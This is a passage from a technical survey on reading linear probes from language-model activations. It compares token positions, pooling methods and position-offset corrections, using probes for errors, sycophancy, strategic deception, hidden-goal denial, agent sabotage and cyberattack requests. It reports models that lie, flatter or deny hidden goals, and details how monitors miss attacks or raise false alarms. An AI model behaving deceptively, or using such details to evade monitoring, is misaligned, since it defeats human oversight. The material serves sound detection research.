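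The researchers let the models answer freely, labelled each answer as right or wrong, and trained linear probes at different tokens to predict the label. They chose the best layer for each token on validation data. The table gives the AUROCs for trivia questions, sentences that test gender bias in resolving pronouns, and mathematics.

| Token read | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, pronouns | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama-3 8B, trivia | Llama-3 8B, pronouns | Llama-3 8B, maths |
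|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token was best in every column, although its lead over the last generated token was only 0.02 for Llama-3 on trivia. The signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the response went on, peaked at the answer, and rose again towards the end to a lower level.

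Orgad and colleagues argue that a prompt token is inherently inaccurate for this purpose, because the same prompt can lead to a right answer in one sample and a wrong one in another. Such a token can still predict how likely the model is to be right. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A score based only on which half a question belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.81 over all answers, and 0.5 among several answers to the same question. The values of 0.72 to 0.82 at the end of the question are compatible with such a score.

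That argument doesn't fully explain the table. The models always chose the likeliest next token, so each prompt had only one possible answer, and in principle the activations at the end of the question could have determined whether it was right. The gap suggests that a linear probe can't yet read whether the answer is correct at that point, or that its correctness is determined while the model writes it.

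*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on this result and also reads the matching tokens in the question, such as the state's name in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" A monitor that reads the answer token must wait for the answer and then locate it. The probes also failed to transfer between tasks that need different skills, so choosing a good position doesn't produce a general error detector.

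The same logic applies to other traits when the reply depends on one word. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) studies replies to professors who state a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic and candid replies share a template and usually differ in their final content word. A difference in means at the last token of the reply was the best detector on new claims about arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.879. The researchers warn that the probe may partly detect whether the reply repeats the user's words, because they didn't compare sycophantic agreement with agreement where the user was right.

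### Deception probes

A lie is a statement, so the response is a natural place to look for one. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3 70B with pairs of conversations. In each pair, the system prompt tells the assistant to be honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact, and the researchers insert the same true statement as the reply in both, cutting off its ending so that the sentence could still turn out true or false.

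The probe is trained only on the tokens of the shortened reply. These tokens are identical in both versions, so any difference in their activations must come from attention to the system prompt. The score for a new response is the average of the probe's scores over the response tokens. On tests of strategic deception, such as hiding insider trading, the AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

Bajwa and Poesio repeated the design on Llama-3.1 8B and tested the probes on two sets of responses. In the first, with 27 scenarios, the honest and deceptive examples have the same reply, and facts in the system prompt determine whether it is a lie. Four of the five probes had AUROCs above 0.95. In the second, with 371 scenarios, the prompt is the same and the reply differs, so the probe must distinguish false statements from true ones. The best probe reached only 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original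 probe on the larger model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the difference in model size explains the gap between those two probes. The gap between the two tests may simply reflect that the first has the same structure as the training data.

The training labels are a further problem, because they record the instruction and not the lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the share of examples where the two agree, when half of the examples have each instruction and the situation tempts the model to lie:

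½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% when told to deceive, the labels agree with its behaviour in 80% of cases. Jayabahu also inserted replies that made no claim about the fact in question, so none could be a lie, and the probes still distinguished the two instructions. A high score can therefore reflect an instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it.

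The choice of instruction also affects probe performance more than the choice of tokens. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares about 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in performance to the system prompts used for fitting, more than to the layer or the method of combining tokens.

Several studies from 2026 add a question about the original reply and read the tokens of the model's next answer, instead of scoring the reply itself. *Did you lie?* (2026) reads the "yes" or "no" that the model gives when asked whether it lied in its last message. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.82 across models, compared with 0.79 for two other wordings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe that asks whether the last response was deceptive, fills in "No" as the answer and reads the final token.

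In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) add the question "Did you respond truthfully?", score the prompt once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtract the second score from the first to get a contrast. For example, if a lie scores 2.5 with "Yes." and 0.5 with "No.", the contrast is 2.0. If an honest reply scores 0.7 and 1.9, the contrast is −1.2. Subtracting removes any effect that the conversation's topic has on both scores equally, such as adding 3 to each. Their simpler probes read the last token before the end-of-turn marker, and the more complex ones read all tokens of the added question and answer.

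These probes were trained on about 153,000 labelled conversations. In one test environment, they detected hidden sabotage by agents with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the text of the agents' actions. Such a follow-up doesn't always help. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), it helped a lot on one dataset with Llama models and had no effect on another. With Qwen models, it lowered the AUROC on every dataset.

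### Text-only classifiers, identical replies and stock phrases

The simplest check on a response score is a classifier that uses only the text. A common version fits a logistic regression to the word counts of each text, with less weight on words that appear in most texts (a scheme called TF-IDF). It has the same form as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats every such baseline, and measures that evidence by the margin in percentage points.

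A single word-count classifier may be too weak a baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares the probe with the best of several baselines, which use single words, word pairs, short character sequences and text length. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, and a probe on the average token embedding before the first layer.

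Comparing a probe with a text classifier can change how impressive the probe looks. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier that read Gemma-3 12B's responses had AUROCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions. The activation probe's AUROCs were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama-3.1 8B, they were 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the classifier's.

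The baseline must also use the same text as the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that before the model reasoned, probes barely beat a classifier that used only the prompt text, and that afterwards they clearly beat it. It concludes that information about the decision appears during the reasoning. That is likely, but the later probes could also draw on the chain of thought, where the model might have written its decision in plain words.

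Identical replies under different prompts remove this difficulty, because a classifier that reads only the reply must score exactly 0.5. A probe on the activations can still pick up the text of the prompt, as Jayabahu's inserted replies show. Hollinsworth and colleagues held the whole visible conversation constant. They tested eight models that pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven from earlier work and one they trained. When two of these models deny a goal that only one of them has, that model is lying and the other is telling the truth. With the chains of thought removed, a probe separated the activations of the lying and truthful models with an AUROC of 99.5%.

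No text monitor could do that, but the models' own answer probabilities did about as well as the probe overall. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 91.3% for the probability that a model gave to admitting a lie and 90.8% for the most complex probe. The model that the researchers trained themselves both pursues and denies its goal only with business customers. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to these users and 2% of those to other users. The researchers suggest that the persona shown to the other users may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case the denial would not be a lie by their definition.

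If a test set of wrong answers includes stock refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", a probe can score well on them by recognising the phrase. Orgad and colleagues removed such replies from their data because refusals are easy to classify as incorrect. This works for studying errors, but a researcher studying refusal needs those replies. Leaving the phrase out of the scored tokens keeps the replies, but later tokens can still attend to the phrase and carry its content. A stronger test begins the replies to both refused and accepted requests with the same neutral opening and scores only that opening. This combines removing the phrase with the identical-reply control, but the probe then reads text that the model didn't write.

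## Averages, maxima and learned weights over many tokens

A text of 200 tokens has 200 direction scores, and pooling combines them into the single score a detector needs. Persona vectors and most deception probes pool by averaging over the reply. Other formulas give more weight to particular tokens, and text length and the chat template affect them differently.

### The pooling formulas

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the activations of the n tokens at one layer, w the concept direction, and sₜ = w · xₜ the direction score of token t.

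| Pooling | Score of the text | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | 1 for the last token, 0 for the others |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 1/n for every token |
| Maximum | the largest of s₁, …, sₙ | 1 for the highest-scoring token, 0 for the others |
| Softmax | Σₜ aₜ sₜ, with aₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ) | grows with the token's own score |
| Attention | Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q · xᵤ) | learned in training |

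Softmax pooling gives a score between the mean and the maximum. For three tokens with scores 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the pooled score is 1.57, compared with a mean of 0.67 and a maximum of 2.

Attention pooling learns a query vector q, which sets each token's weight, and a value vector v, which replaces the concept direction and sets each token's score. Because the two vectors are separate, a token can have a large weight and a low score. For example, a probe can learn to give most of the weight to the word that answers a question, whether that word's score is high or low.

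For the mean, it doesn't matter whether a researcher averages the activations and then projects the result, or projects every activation and then averages the scores:

(1/n) Σₜ (w · xₜ) = w · ((1/n) Σₜ xₜ)

Averaging the dot products of several activations with a direction gives the same result as taking the dot product of their average with that direction, because the dot product is linear. This equality fails for the cosine. For example, the activations (8, 0) and (0, 2) have cosines of 1 and 0 with the direction (1, 0), which average 0.5, but the average activation (4, 1) has a cosine of 0.97 because the longer activation dominates the average. The equality also fails when a probe passes each activation through a small neural network, or turns each score into a probability, before averaging.

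For the maximum, the order of pooling and scoring matters even with dot products. If the direction is (1, 1) and two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), both tokens score 3, so the maximum score is 3. The coordinate-by-coordinate maximum of the activations is (3, 3), which scores 6. Papers use "max pooling" for both operations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest token score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) first reduce the activations to one vector and then score it.

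### How length changes the score

Suppose one token in a text scores 10 and all the others score 0. The mean is 0.5 if the text has 20 tokens and 0.05 if it has 200. A threshold of 0.25 on the mean would flag the short text and miss the long one, although both contain the same high-scoring token. This effect is called dilution. It does not affect the maximum, which is 10 in both texts.

Softmax pooling resists dilution only when the highest score is large enough. If one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, that token has a weight of about 22,000 before normalisation, compared with 1 for each of the others. The pooled score is then 9.99 in the short text and 9.91 in the long one. If the token scores 3 instead, the pooled scores are 1.54 and 0.28.

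Template tokens can cause the opposite error, a high score for a text that doesn't contain the concept. Suppose the template has five tokens that each score 10, and every content token scores 0. The mean for a prompt with n content tokens is then 50 / (n + 5), which depends only on length. It is 5 for a prompt with 5 content tokens and 1 for a prompt with 45. If the harmful prompts in a test set are shorter than the harmless ones, the mean will separate the two classes without any information about harm.

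### Which tokens to mask

The remedy is a mask, a list of tokens that the pooling step leaves out. Every mask should include padding tokens, which software adds to shorter texts when it processes several at once.

The first token of a sequence can attend only to itself. Chat prompts always open with the same marker, so this token has the same activation whatever the user asks. In many models, including the Llama family, its activation also has a norm many times larger than those of ordinary tokens in the middle layers. Including it in an average can therefore distort a concept direction as well as a score. Suppose its norm is 500, the harmful prompts have 10 tokens and the harmless ones 20. Averaging over tokens adds a tenth of the first activation to each harmful prompt's average and a twentieth to each harmless one's. The difference in means then contains a component of norm 500 × (1/10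 − 1/20) = 25 that reflects only prompt length. If the score is the maximum over tokens, a first token that scores higher than all the others would give every text the same score.

The other template tokens before the instruction carry no information about it either. Those after the instruction do carry some, so masking them discards it. In the France example, ten of the sixteen tokens belong to the template. Bajwa and Poesio removed all template tokens from their data on high-stakes requests, where they made up 53% of a training example. They argue that these tokens are identical in both classes and dilute the signal, but the activations at the template tokens after the instruction may still differ between classes.

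If the template made up 53% of every text and always had the same average score, every pooled score would shrink by the same factor and shift by the same amount, so the AUROC wouldn't change. The ranking changes when the template's share varies from text to text, as it does whenever prompts differ in length.

Masks also keep the label out of the pooled tokens. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data have a system prompt that contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so they pool only the reply, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in the example they print. For sycophancy, they leave out the user's message because a probe could otherwise detect from that message alone that the user's claim is false. For high stakes, they keep the text of every speaker, since anyone in a conversation can raise the stakes. Even with a mask, the label can reach the reply through attention, as Jayabahu's inserted replies showed.

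### When the concept runs through the whole text

A small calculation shows when averaging helps. Suppose each token's score has a random error of standard deviation σ, independent of the others, and the concept raises the score by δ at k of the n tokens. The mean rises by kδ/n and has an error of σ/√n, so the concept shifts it by

(k / √n) × (δ / σ)

standard errors. Reading just one of the k tokens gives a shift of δ/σ. Averaging is therefore better when k is greater than √n. In a text of 100 tokens, the concept would have to affect more than ten of them. Errors at neighbouring tokens tend to be similar, which raises that number, but a researcher who reads one token also has to know which one to read.

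Whether a request is high-stakes usually depends on the whole situation. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on Llama-3.1 8B with 1,500 high-stakes user messages, such as a plea for help with a dam that might fail, and 1,500 low-stakes ones, such as a request for ideas for a park. They tested the probes on 2,984 real conversations. Logistic regression with mean pooling did best, with an AUROC of 0.774, followed by attention pooling at 0.755 and a difference in means with mean pooling at 0.737. The two last-token probes scored 0.687 and 0.686. Every probe scored 0.20 to 0.28 higher on held-out messages similar to its training data, so the change of data lowered AUROC more than using the worst pooling method instead of the best.

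The mean is also the natural choice for measuring how much of a text concerns a concept. Suppose a paragraph has ten equally long sentences, k of them about the environment, and the average score is 4 in those k sentences and 0 in the others. The paragraph's mean is then 0.4k, while its maximum is about the same whether k is 1 or 10. Hazenoot and colleagues built paragraphs like these from sentences about environmental, social and governance (ESG) topics in company reports and news. Across three topics and four models, the rank correlation between k and the score of a mean-pooled probe was 0.82 to 0.93. It was 0.61 to 0.89 for probes with the pooling that had been most accurate on single sentences, usually the last token or the maximum. The paragraphs are artificial, and no human graded how much of the concept they contain.

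### When a few tokens carry the concept

In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies share a template and the last content word conveys almost the whole concept. On new data from the same domains, the last-token probes scored highest, at 0.976 for the difference in means and 0.975 for logistic regression. The attention probe scored 0.974, and the two mean-pooled probes scored lowest, both on this data and on arithmetic claims.

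The shared opening of the replies explains why the mean did badly. In a matched pair, the user's message and the opening are the same, so their activations cancel in the difference in means. With twelve tokens and a difference only at the last, mean pooling gives a direction that points the same way as the last-token direction but is a twelfth as long. Rescaling would fix the length, but when the probe scores a new reply, the other eleven tokens still add variation unrelated to sycophancy.

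Attention pooling can learn to avoid this. In one reply that Bajwa and Poesio examined, the attention probe gave 0.38 of its weight to the word that echoed the user's answer. An average over a dozen tokens would have given it 0.08. The learned weights also seem to have helped with steering. The attention probe's direction was the only one of three that moved the model's judgement of sycophancy steadily as the steering strength increased. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with the last-token directions, which might have worked as well.

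In their deception study, Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words from each training reply, so the last token is an arbitrary word in the middle of a sentence. On the two new test sets combined, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.571 at the last token. Mean pooling raised this to 0.722, and replacing logistic regression with a difference in means at the last token raised it nearly as much, to 0.696.

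Learned weights have to be fitted to examples. On Llama-3 8B, an attention probe fits two vectors of 4,096 numbers, while a linear probe fits one. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with mean, maximum, last-token, softmax and attention pooling on spam emails with Gemma-2 9B, and on dishonest answers with Llama-3.3 70B. With only 1 to 10 positive examples, adding many negative ones helped. Compared with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, using 1,750 ordinary emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average, and using 340 honest answers raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty.

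On the spam task, the attention probes had lower AUROCs when ordinary emails far outnumbered spam, but with balanced data they often caught many spam emails at a false-positive rate of 1%. The lower AUROCs may be due to the training rather than to attention pooling itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the rare class extra weight when they trained the linear probes, but they describe no such correction for the attention probes.

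### When the model reaches a decision at the end

Some properties become clear only when the text is complete. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.3 70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet before it, and 971 Reddit paragraphs that contain a question.

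In early layers, a difference in means had an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.65 with either mean or last-token pooling. In deeper layers, the last-token AUROC rose to about 0.8 and was generally higher than with mean pooling. This fits how attention works, since it takes several layers for information from earlier tokens to reach the last one. Trained classifiers at the last token reached about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit, and mean pooling didn't improve on them. Mean-pooling results also varied sharply from layer to layer on the Reddit paragraphs, which average 58.5 tokens compared with 38.9 for the Twitter texts. Yao and colleagues attribute this variation to dilution.

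They also averaged over the last five or ten tokens, and over the question alone. On Twitter these averages were often as good as the last token, and sometimes slightly better in the middle layers. On Reddit they were often worse, especially with Qwen3 32B. Causal attention may explain the result for the question tokens. In the Twitter data the context comes before the question, so the question's tokens can attend to all of it. Reddit writers often ask a question and then answer it, and the question's tokens can't attend to that answer.

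Reading the last token doesn't remove the influence of text length. The 1% of Reddit paragraphs that scored highest on the last-token direction fitted to Reddit data averaged 188.8 tokens, more than three times the dataset average. Yao and colleagues suggest that this direction responds to rhetorical questions that organise a long argument. That may be right, but 1% of this dataset is at most ten paragraphs, and a direction that partly measured length would produce the same ranking.

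In the ESG study, Hazenoot and colleagues also read the last token when the model is about to answer. They put each sentence into a prompt that asks about the concept and, in most cases, ends with words such as "Final answer:". They used 2,000 sentences per topic, and their probe combines nearly all the layers. The table gives the accuracy for the three models with complete results for two of the topics.

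| Model | Environmental, last | Environmental, mean | Environmental, maximum | Social, last | Social, mean | Social, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.943 | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.920 |

Hazenoot and colleagues report that the last token works best for environmental sentences and the maximum works best for social and governance ones. For environmental sentences, the last token led by 0.001 in one model, or two sentences in 2,000, and the maximum led in the other two models in the table. For governance, the maximum led by 0.004 in the best model. Only the social result looks solid, because the maximum beat the last token by 0.7 to 1.9 points in all four models, including Gemma-4 31B. A sentence may count as social because of one phrase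 about wages or safety, which would favour the maximum, but the study doesn't test this.

The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the pooling. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven prompts on the governance sentences with three models. Accuracy varied between prompts by 3.2 to 4.8 points for last-token probes and by 0.6 to 2.4 points for mean-pooled probes. The last token comes directly after the prompt's closing words, so a change there affects the whole reading, while an average spreads the effect over many tokens. The average can still be the wrong choice for a concept that depends on the model's reaction to a complete request, as it was for task preferences on Gemma-3 27B.

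### Inputs of up to a million tokens

The differences between pooling methods are much larger on very long texts. Kramár and colleagues built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because a million activations per example don't fit in the training hardware's memory, and then tested them on long inputs. The harmless inputs were coding requests with whole code repositories attached, averaging over 900,000 tokens. They made the attacks by inserting harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

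A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token input. If each of its tokens scored 10 and all the others 0, the mean would be about 0.001. Attention pooling has a similar problem because its weights sum to 1. For one token to receive half of the total weight when all the others are equal, its exponent q · x must exceed theirs by 6.9 in a text of 1,000 tokens and by 13.7 in one of 900,000. Training on short texts does not require the probe to learn such a large gap.

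The maximum has the reverse problem, since each extra token adds another chance of an accidental high score. Suppose one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, independently of the others. Then 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token texts cause a false alarm, compared with 59% of harmless 900,000-token texts. False alarms are more common still if the direction was fitted on averages or at the last token and gives high scores to ordinary tokens elsewhere in the text.

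Kramár and colleagues found both kinds of failure. Their maximum-based method, MultiMax, has several heads, each with its own value vector, and adds up the heads' highest token scores.

| Pooling | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average of linear scores | 1.73% | 13.55% |
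| MultiMax, on a probe trained with attention pooling | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax, in training and use | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The moving average and the windowed averages are compromises between the mean and the maximum. The moving average at each token is half that token's score plus half the previous average. If one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the moving average peaks at 5, while ten such tokens in a row bring it to almost 10. With a plain average over ten-token windows, the highest window average is 1 for the single token and 10 for the run. With both methods, an isolated high score counts for less than a sustained run, and the rest of the text doesn't dilute either one.

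The first and third rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained with mean pooling, so the contrast comes mostly from how Kramár and colleagues combined the scores afterwards. Switching from the mean to the moving average also helped on shorter inputs, where the share of jailbreaks missed fell from 70.48% to 2.95% and the share of multi-turn attacks missed fell from 63.32% to 5.41%. But the moving average also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8.20% for the mean, so much of the improvement came from flagging more inputs of every kind.

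Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short validation prompts and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. With this weighting, the window probe had a total test error of 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the mean and 8.63% for the moving average. The attention probe that was also trained on long inputs did slightly better, at 2.38%, but took 22 times the resources to train.

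## Fitting at one position and scoring at another

Pooling often applies a direction to tokens that were not used to fit it. The same mismatch can arise when a researcher reads a single token from each text, if that token differs across the data. The scores then include a term that depends on the token and is unrelated to the concept.

### The position offset

Let w be a concept direction, x the activation of a text at position t, and mₜ the average activation at that position over many texts. The direction score splits into two parts:

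w · x = w · mₜ + w · (x − mₜ)

The first part, the position offset, is the same for every text at position t, so it can't distinguish one text from another. Any information about the concept is in the second part.

Reading every text at the same position adds the same offset to every score. This shifts the right threshold by that offset but doesn't change the ranking of the texts, so the AUROC stays the same. If the position varies between texts, the offset varies too, and the scores correlate with anything that varies with position, such as length or source, even if the model doesn't represent length or source along w.

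The offset causes this problem in scoring even when the direction itself is free of it. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write each activation as a sum of four parts:

activation = overall mean + position mean + text mean + remainder

The position mean is the average at one position over all texts, and the text mean is the average of one text over all positions, both measured from the overall mean. The remainder is whatever is left. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split into a positional and a semantic vector. A difference in means at one position subtracts activations that share the overall mean and the position mean, so both cancel:

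dₜ = (difference in text means) + (difference in remainders at position t)

If the researcher fits the direction by reading harmful texts at one position and harmless texts at another, the mean activations at the two positions don't cancel. The direction then contains the difference between the positions, and no later correction to the scores can remove it.

Song and Zhong compared the size of the position means with that of the activations, after subtracting the overall mean from the activations. Averaged over layers, the ratio was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the texts. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding and Llama 2 doesn't, which probably explains much of the gap. These ratios are for ordinary text. At the end of a chat prompt, each position also has its own fixed token, so the position means there include that token's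 effect and may differ more from one another.

They also found that the position means and the text means are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.04 to 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2. The offset can still be large when the cosine is small, because the position means can be long. For example, if the means of two positions are 50 apart, and the line between them has a cosine of 0.1 with a direction of length 1, the offsets differ by 5.

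### Two sets of prompts read at different tokens

Suppose a researcher has two sets of 100 prompts, and half of each set contains the concept. The prompts in the first set have 12 tokens each, and a script that applies the chat template reads them at a template token, where the offset is 3. The prompts in the second set have 60 tokens each, and another script reads them at the last instruction token, where the offset is 8. The concept adds 2 to the score at both tokens.

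| Set | Token read | Score without the concept | Score with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token prompts | template token | 3 | 5 |
| 60-token prompts | last instruction token | 8 | 10 |

The average of all 200 scores is 6.5. The two sets lie 2.5 below and above it, and within each set the scores lie 1 below and above the set's own average. The variance is therefore 2.5² + 1² = 7.25, and the standard deviation is 2.69. The correlation of the score with length is 2.5 / 2.69 = 0.93, and its correlation with the concept is 1 / 2.69 = 0.37. More generally, if the offsets differ by Δ and the concept adds δ, the two correlations are

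Δ / √(Δ² + δ²) and δ / √(Δ² + δ²)

Length has no effect on the score in this example, but a researcher who looked only at these numbers might conclude that the direction mostly tracks length. If the script had read both sets at the template token, the scores would have been 3 and 5 in each set.

Centring corrects the scores by subtracting each position's average, which is 4 for the template token and 9 for the last instruction token. The scores become −1 without the concept and +1 with it in both sets. Their correlation with length becomes 0, and their correlation with the concept becomes 1.

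The raw scores also make the direction look like a worse detector than it is. Over all 200 prompts, their AUROC for the concept is 0.75, because a long prompt without the concept scores 8 and a short prompt with it scores 5. A threshold of 4, which is perfect for the short prompts, would flag every long one. The threshold can fail in this way even when all the prompts in use are scored at one position, if the researcher set it at another. The AUROC at the new position would still be perfect, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

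The mismatch can also make a direction look better than it is. Suppose 80 of the long prompts and 20 of the short ones contain the concept. The raw AUROC rises to 0.96, since the offset now usually shifts scores toward the right answer. Reversing the shares lowers the AUROC to 0.36. The direction and the activations are the same in all three cases, and only the mix of prompts differs.

Centring is less reliable when the concept is unbalanced across prompt lengths. In the 80/20 case, the averages are 3.4 for the short prompts and 9.6 for the long ones, which include part of the concept's effect as well as the offset. After subtracting them, the scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the concept instead of 1. With labelled data, the researcher can instead subtract the midpoint of the two class averages at each position, and these midpoints are again 4 and 9. If every long prompt contains the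 concept and no short one does, no form of centring can help, because neither position has prompts both with and without the concept to compare.

Cosine scores need a different correction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* points out that a linear probe's score depends only on the component of an activation along the probe's weights, so movement at right angles to them leaves the score unchanged. Such movement can change a cosine, however, because it can change the activation's length. With the direction (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (3, 12) both have a dot product of 3, but their cosines are 0.6 and 0.24. A researcher who uses cosines should therefore subtract the position's average activation before computing the cosine, because subtracting an average cosine afterwards doesn't undo the change in length.

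Some probes already centre their inputs, but they use the average from the position where they were trained. The probe in the study by Goel and colleagues standardises activations before training, which typically means subtracting each coordinate's training average and dividing by its standard deviation. If such a probe were used at another token with the same averages and standard deviations, the difference between the two positions' averages would add an offset to its scores. Recomputing these values at the new token would remove the offset.

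### A shifted offset and a changed direction

In the decomposition, the difference in remainders can vary with position, so the concept's direction may differ from token to token, and centring can't correct for that.

Suppose the concept adds (2, 0) to activations at position A and (0.5, 2) at position B, and a researcher fits the direction (1, 0) at A. At B, the concept raises scores along this direction by only 0.5, and subtracting a constant from the scores doesn't change that difference. If activations at B also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the AUROC there is 0.64, while a direction refitted at B would reach 0.93. If the concept added (−1, 2) at B instead, the direction from A would usually rank texts with the concept below those without it.

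A difference in the spread of the activations can cause a similar loss even when the concept has the same average effect at both positions. A trained classifier gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class. Suppose the concept adds (2, 2) at both positions, and the variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 9 at A, and 9 and 1 at B. The best weights at A are proportional to (9, 1), and they give an AUROC of 0.93 at A and 0.70 at B. The plain difference in means, (2, 2), gives 0.81 at both, so it is worse than the trained classifier at A but better at B.

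To tell the cases apart, a researcher can read held-out texts only at the new position and compute the AUROC twice, once with the old direction and once with a direction refitted there. A constant offset can't affect either AUROC.

| Old direction at the new position | Refitted direction at the new position | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The offset may have shifted | Centre the scores or reset the threshold |
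| Low | High | The concept's direction, or the spread around it, has changed | Refit at the new position |
| Low | Low | A linear score can't read the concept there with these data | Read another token |

*Represented but misread* made this comparison between versions of a model instead of between positions. The researchers trained a probe on one version of a model, from before or after post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and tested it on the other. They measured the drop in d′, the gap between the classes in standard deviations, which a constant shift doesn't affect. At the last prompt position, the drop grew with depth in every model and task, although refitted probes could still read the information. This matches the second row of the table. The drop was small at the positions of the text itself, so a change in the direction at one token doesn't imply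 a change at the others.

The context can also change a direction while the token stays the same. Gilg and colleagues applied probes for task preferences across personas set by a prompt, and predicted and actual utilities typically correlated at 0.4 to 0.7. They also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 122B into a sadistic persona. The correlations between that model and the default one were −0.10 and +0.05, compared with 0.94 within the default model and 0.71 within the sadistic one. A correlation ignores constant offsets, so centring wouldn't have raised the correlations across contexts.

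*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information which scores as factual at the start of a long conversation can score as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This happens to information relevant to the conversation, while generic information mostly keeps its scores. The change therefore differs from a position offset, which would shift both kinds equally, and from a rotated direction, which would normally disrupt both. Neither centring nor refitting is an obvious fix, because the model may represent the same statement differently after what the user has told it.

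The choice of position can reverse the outcome of a transfer test. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes for a person's role in a sentence, using pairs such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on an unseen pair, such as driver and passenger. At the last token of the sentence, accuracy on the new pair was 0.283, well below chance. At the token that names the person, the same kind of probe transferred above chance. The paper attributes the last-token result to the probing set-up. Someone who read only the last token could have concluded that the model has no general representation of the role.

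### A last-token direction applied to every token

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) directly measured the loss from fitting at one position and scoring at another. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, each at a layer just under halfway through the network. They tested truthfulness on 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which often attract false answers, and sentiment on 2,000 Yelp reviews. They gave the models plain text without a chat template.

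They fitted a family of directions to the activations at the last token of each text. The family ranges from the difference in means to a direction that also corrects for the spread within each class, as the classifier in the earlier example does. They then scored new texts with these directions, using either the score at the last token or the highest score among the tokens of the answer or whole review, excluding special tokens. They selected the best direction for each method on one held-out part of the data and compared the methods on another.

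| Concept | Model | AUROC at the last token | Change with the maximum over all tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 (−0.066 to −0.036) |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 (−0.114 to −0.073) |
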